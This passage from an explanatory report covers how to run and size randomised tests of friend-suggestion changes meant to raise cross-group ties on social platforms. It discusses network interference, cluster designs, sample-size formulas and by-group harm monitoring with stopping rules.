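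The researchers report network size from the simulation but not how many of the ties crossed group lines. In the simulation, nobody joins, leaves or drops a friend, and all new ties come from suggestions. The researchers set the strength of each influence by hand. Other evidence on how disparities change over time is mixed. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which differences in visibility tended to shrink as a social recommendation network evolved, and a 2025 study in which predictive models became less fair over time. The simulation is stronger evidence that an operator must monitor network size by group than that the gap will grow on a particular platform.

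### Why an ordinary test gives the wrong answer

The usual way to test a change is to assign half the members to it at random and compare them with the other half. Interference makes this unreliable for friend suggestions, because a new tie connects two people, and one of them may be in the comparison group.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 members get the new suggestions and each makes 0.4 extra cross-group ties on average. Of these 200 ties, 100 are with other members who get the new suggestions and 100 are with members of the comparison group. Since each tie counts for both people, members who get the new suggestions gain an average of 0.6 ties and those in the comparison group gain 0.2, so the measured effect is 0.4. If the platform launched the change for everyone, there would be 400 extra ties and each person would gain 0.8 on average, twice the measured effect.

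*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) reaches a similar result in simulations where each member who gets the change forms up to five new ties on average. The more ties the change created, the smaller the share of the launch effect that an ordinary test measured. The outcome was how much people posted, which rises as the network becomes denser.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If a popular member answers only ten requests a week, extra requests from people with the new suggestions will crowd out requests from the comparison group, which then makes fewer ties than it would have without the test.

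Counting only the ties that a member initiates, as in the LinkedIn weak-tie experiments, solves the first problem but not the second.

### Randomising clusters

In a better design, the platform gives everyone in a group of connected people the same version of the suggestions. Software finds these groups by dividing the network into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. Most people's new friends then have the same version as they do.

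Facebook has run such tests for years. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two case studies with significant network effects. It also reports that clusters of unequal size could capture interference better than equal ones, with no loss of accuracy after adjusting for differences that existed before the test. LinkedIn developed a different kind of cluster, the ego cluster, made up of a member and that member's contacts. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that the second version of this method increased the sample size fivefold. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that in tests of social sharing the company's clustering method gave more accurate results than assigning users individually.

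Testing by cluster works less well the further suggestions reach. In the example, the test measures (1 + s) / 2 of the true effect, where s is the share of new ties that stay inside the cluster. If 80 percent stay inside, the test measures 90 percent of the effect, and if only half do, it measures 75 percent. In the 2026 simulations, clusters worked well on networks with clear communities when the new friends were friends of friends, because most of these were in the same cluster. Cross-group suggestions often reach outside a person's usual circle, and a wider candidate pool is designed to do so. The changes most likely to increase mixing are therefore the hardest to test. The operator should measure s during the test.

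Kuriksha and Hung (2026), in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*, offer an alternative that needs no clusters. Both work at Meta. Their method assigns people at random and then decides the version for each pair. If both people have the same assignment, the pair gets that version, and otherwise a random draw decides. People assigned to the new version have it in about 75 percent of their pairs, and the others in about 25 percent. The analyst divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure:

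Estimated effect = difference in outcomes / difference in exposure

With the numbers above, this is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, the true effect. The method assumes that the outcome rises in proportion to exposure and that the network is sparse. It also starts from an existing network, whereas friend suggestions create new ties. *Experimentation on Endogenous Graphs* (2024) addresses tests in which the change alters the network, but leaves significant questions open. For now, a cluster test is the safer main design, and the pair method is a useful check.

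The operator can also test for interference. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) describes a test that LinkedIn tried on its feed. The platform assigns the treatment by individual in one part of the population and by cluster in another. If people did not affect one another, both parts should give about the same result, so a clear difference is a sign of interference.

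### How many ties the test needs

Suppose that 20 percent of new ties are cross-group and the operator wants to detect a rise to 21 percent. With the usual standards, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, the required number is:

Ties per arm = 7.85 × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79] / 0.01²

This gives about 25,600 new ties in each arm, if the ties are independent. In a cluster they are not. People in one cluster often share a school, employer or ethnic background, so their ties resemble one another and each adds less information. The operator has to multiply the number by:

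1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of new ties per cluster, and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 for independent ties to 1 for identical ones. The table gives the number of ties needed per arm.

| Similarity within clusters (ρ) | 50 new ties per cluster | 200 new ties per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51,000 | 127,000 |
| 0.05 | 88,000 | 280,000 |
| 0.10 | 151,000 | 535,000 |

Large clusters contain interference better but require far more data. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) gives the extreme case, a single cluster of the whole population. The estimate would be unbiased, but its random error would be about as large as the effect.

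Data from before the test can recover much of the lost precision. The analyst compares clusters by the change in their cross-group share instead of its level. If earlier data explained four-fifths of the differences between clusters, ρ would fall from 0.05 to about 0.01, and a test with 50 ties per cluster would need about 38,000 ties instead of 88,000. Karrer and colleagues found that an adjustment of this kind substantially improved precision.

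Wrong labels push the required number of ties back up. If a method that infers ethnicity from names mislabels 10 percent of people at random, a true rise in the cross-group share from 20 to 21 percent appears as a rise from 30.8 to 31.4 percent. Detecting that smaller rise takes about 82,000 independent ties, more than three times as many as with correct labels. A test of gender mixing will need far fewer ties, because most gender labels come from users themselves.

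Three choices should be fixed before the test starts:

- The main outcome should be the cross-group share of all new ties, including those that people form without a suggestion, since some suggestions merely replace ties people would have made anyway. If suggestions account for half of new ties, they have to become 2 points more mixed to raise the overall share by 1 point.
- The operator should report the number of cross-group ties as well as the share, because a change can raise the share simply by reducing own-group ties.
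- Each group of viewers needs enough data of its own. If the minority makes only a fifth of new ties, the whole test has to be about five times as large to detect a 1-point change among minority viewers.

### What to watch, for how long, and when to stop

The test also has to detect harm, and the measures below cover the main risks. Each operator should adjust the suggested thresholds before the test.

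| Measure, by group | Harm it can reveal | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and blocks, per person and per request | Unwanted contact | Stop if either clearly rises for any group |
| Requests received by the most exposed 1 percent | The same few people filling the reserved places | Lower the cap on appearances if their share rises by a tenth |
| Acceptance rate for each pair of groups | More refusals for the group the change was meant to help | Review if it falls by more than a tenth |
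| New own-group ties of minority members | Loss of support within the group | Review if newcomers make clearly fewer |
| Average number of connections, and lists seen per person | Networks drifting apart behind fair lists | Review if the gap widens compared with the old system |
| Calibration by group pair | Scores going out of date | Recalibrate |
| Total accepted requests and return visits | A worse product | Stop if the loss exceeds the amount agreed in advance |

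The main test is unlikely to detect rare harms. In LinkedIn's published figures, women reported about 47 in every million connection requests. To detect even a doubling of that rate, a test needs about 500,000 requests per arm, before allowing for clusters. If people accept a quarter of requests, 88,000 ties correspond to only about 350,000 requests. Blocks, ignored requests and hidden suggestions are more frequent and will give an earlier warning. The operator should keep reviewing reports after launch, when there are far more of them.

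The main comparison needs at least two months. People take days or weeks to answer requests, and much of a new user's network forms in the first month, so the test should enroll newcomers for a month and follow each of them for a month. After that, the platform could launch the change but keep the old system for about 5 percent of clusters for a year or more. Only a long comparison would reveal the slow divergence that Akpinar and colleagues simulated, because the suggestion lists in their simulation looked fair throughout.

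During a long test, clusters go out of date as people make friends outside them. Kuaishou's researchers list clusters that adapt to a changing network as future work. Until such methods exist, the operator can check every few months what share of new ties still falls inside the clusters, and treat later results with more caution as that share declines.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. An operator who looks five times at the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 14 percent chance of seeing a "significant" effect when there is none. The operator should therefore use a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each look to declare success. The looser 5 percent threshold is reasonable for detecting harm, since pausing a test unnecessarily does little harm compared with exposing people to harassment for another month.

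If the test reaches its planned size and the plausible range for the effect is entirely below 1 point, the operator should end the test and try another part of the system. If the change succeeds, the operator still has to repeat the test from time to time, because the effect of an algorithm depends on the existing mix of ties, as simulations by Ferrara and colleagues showed.
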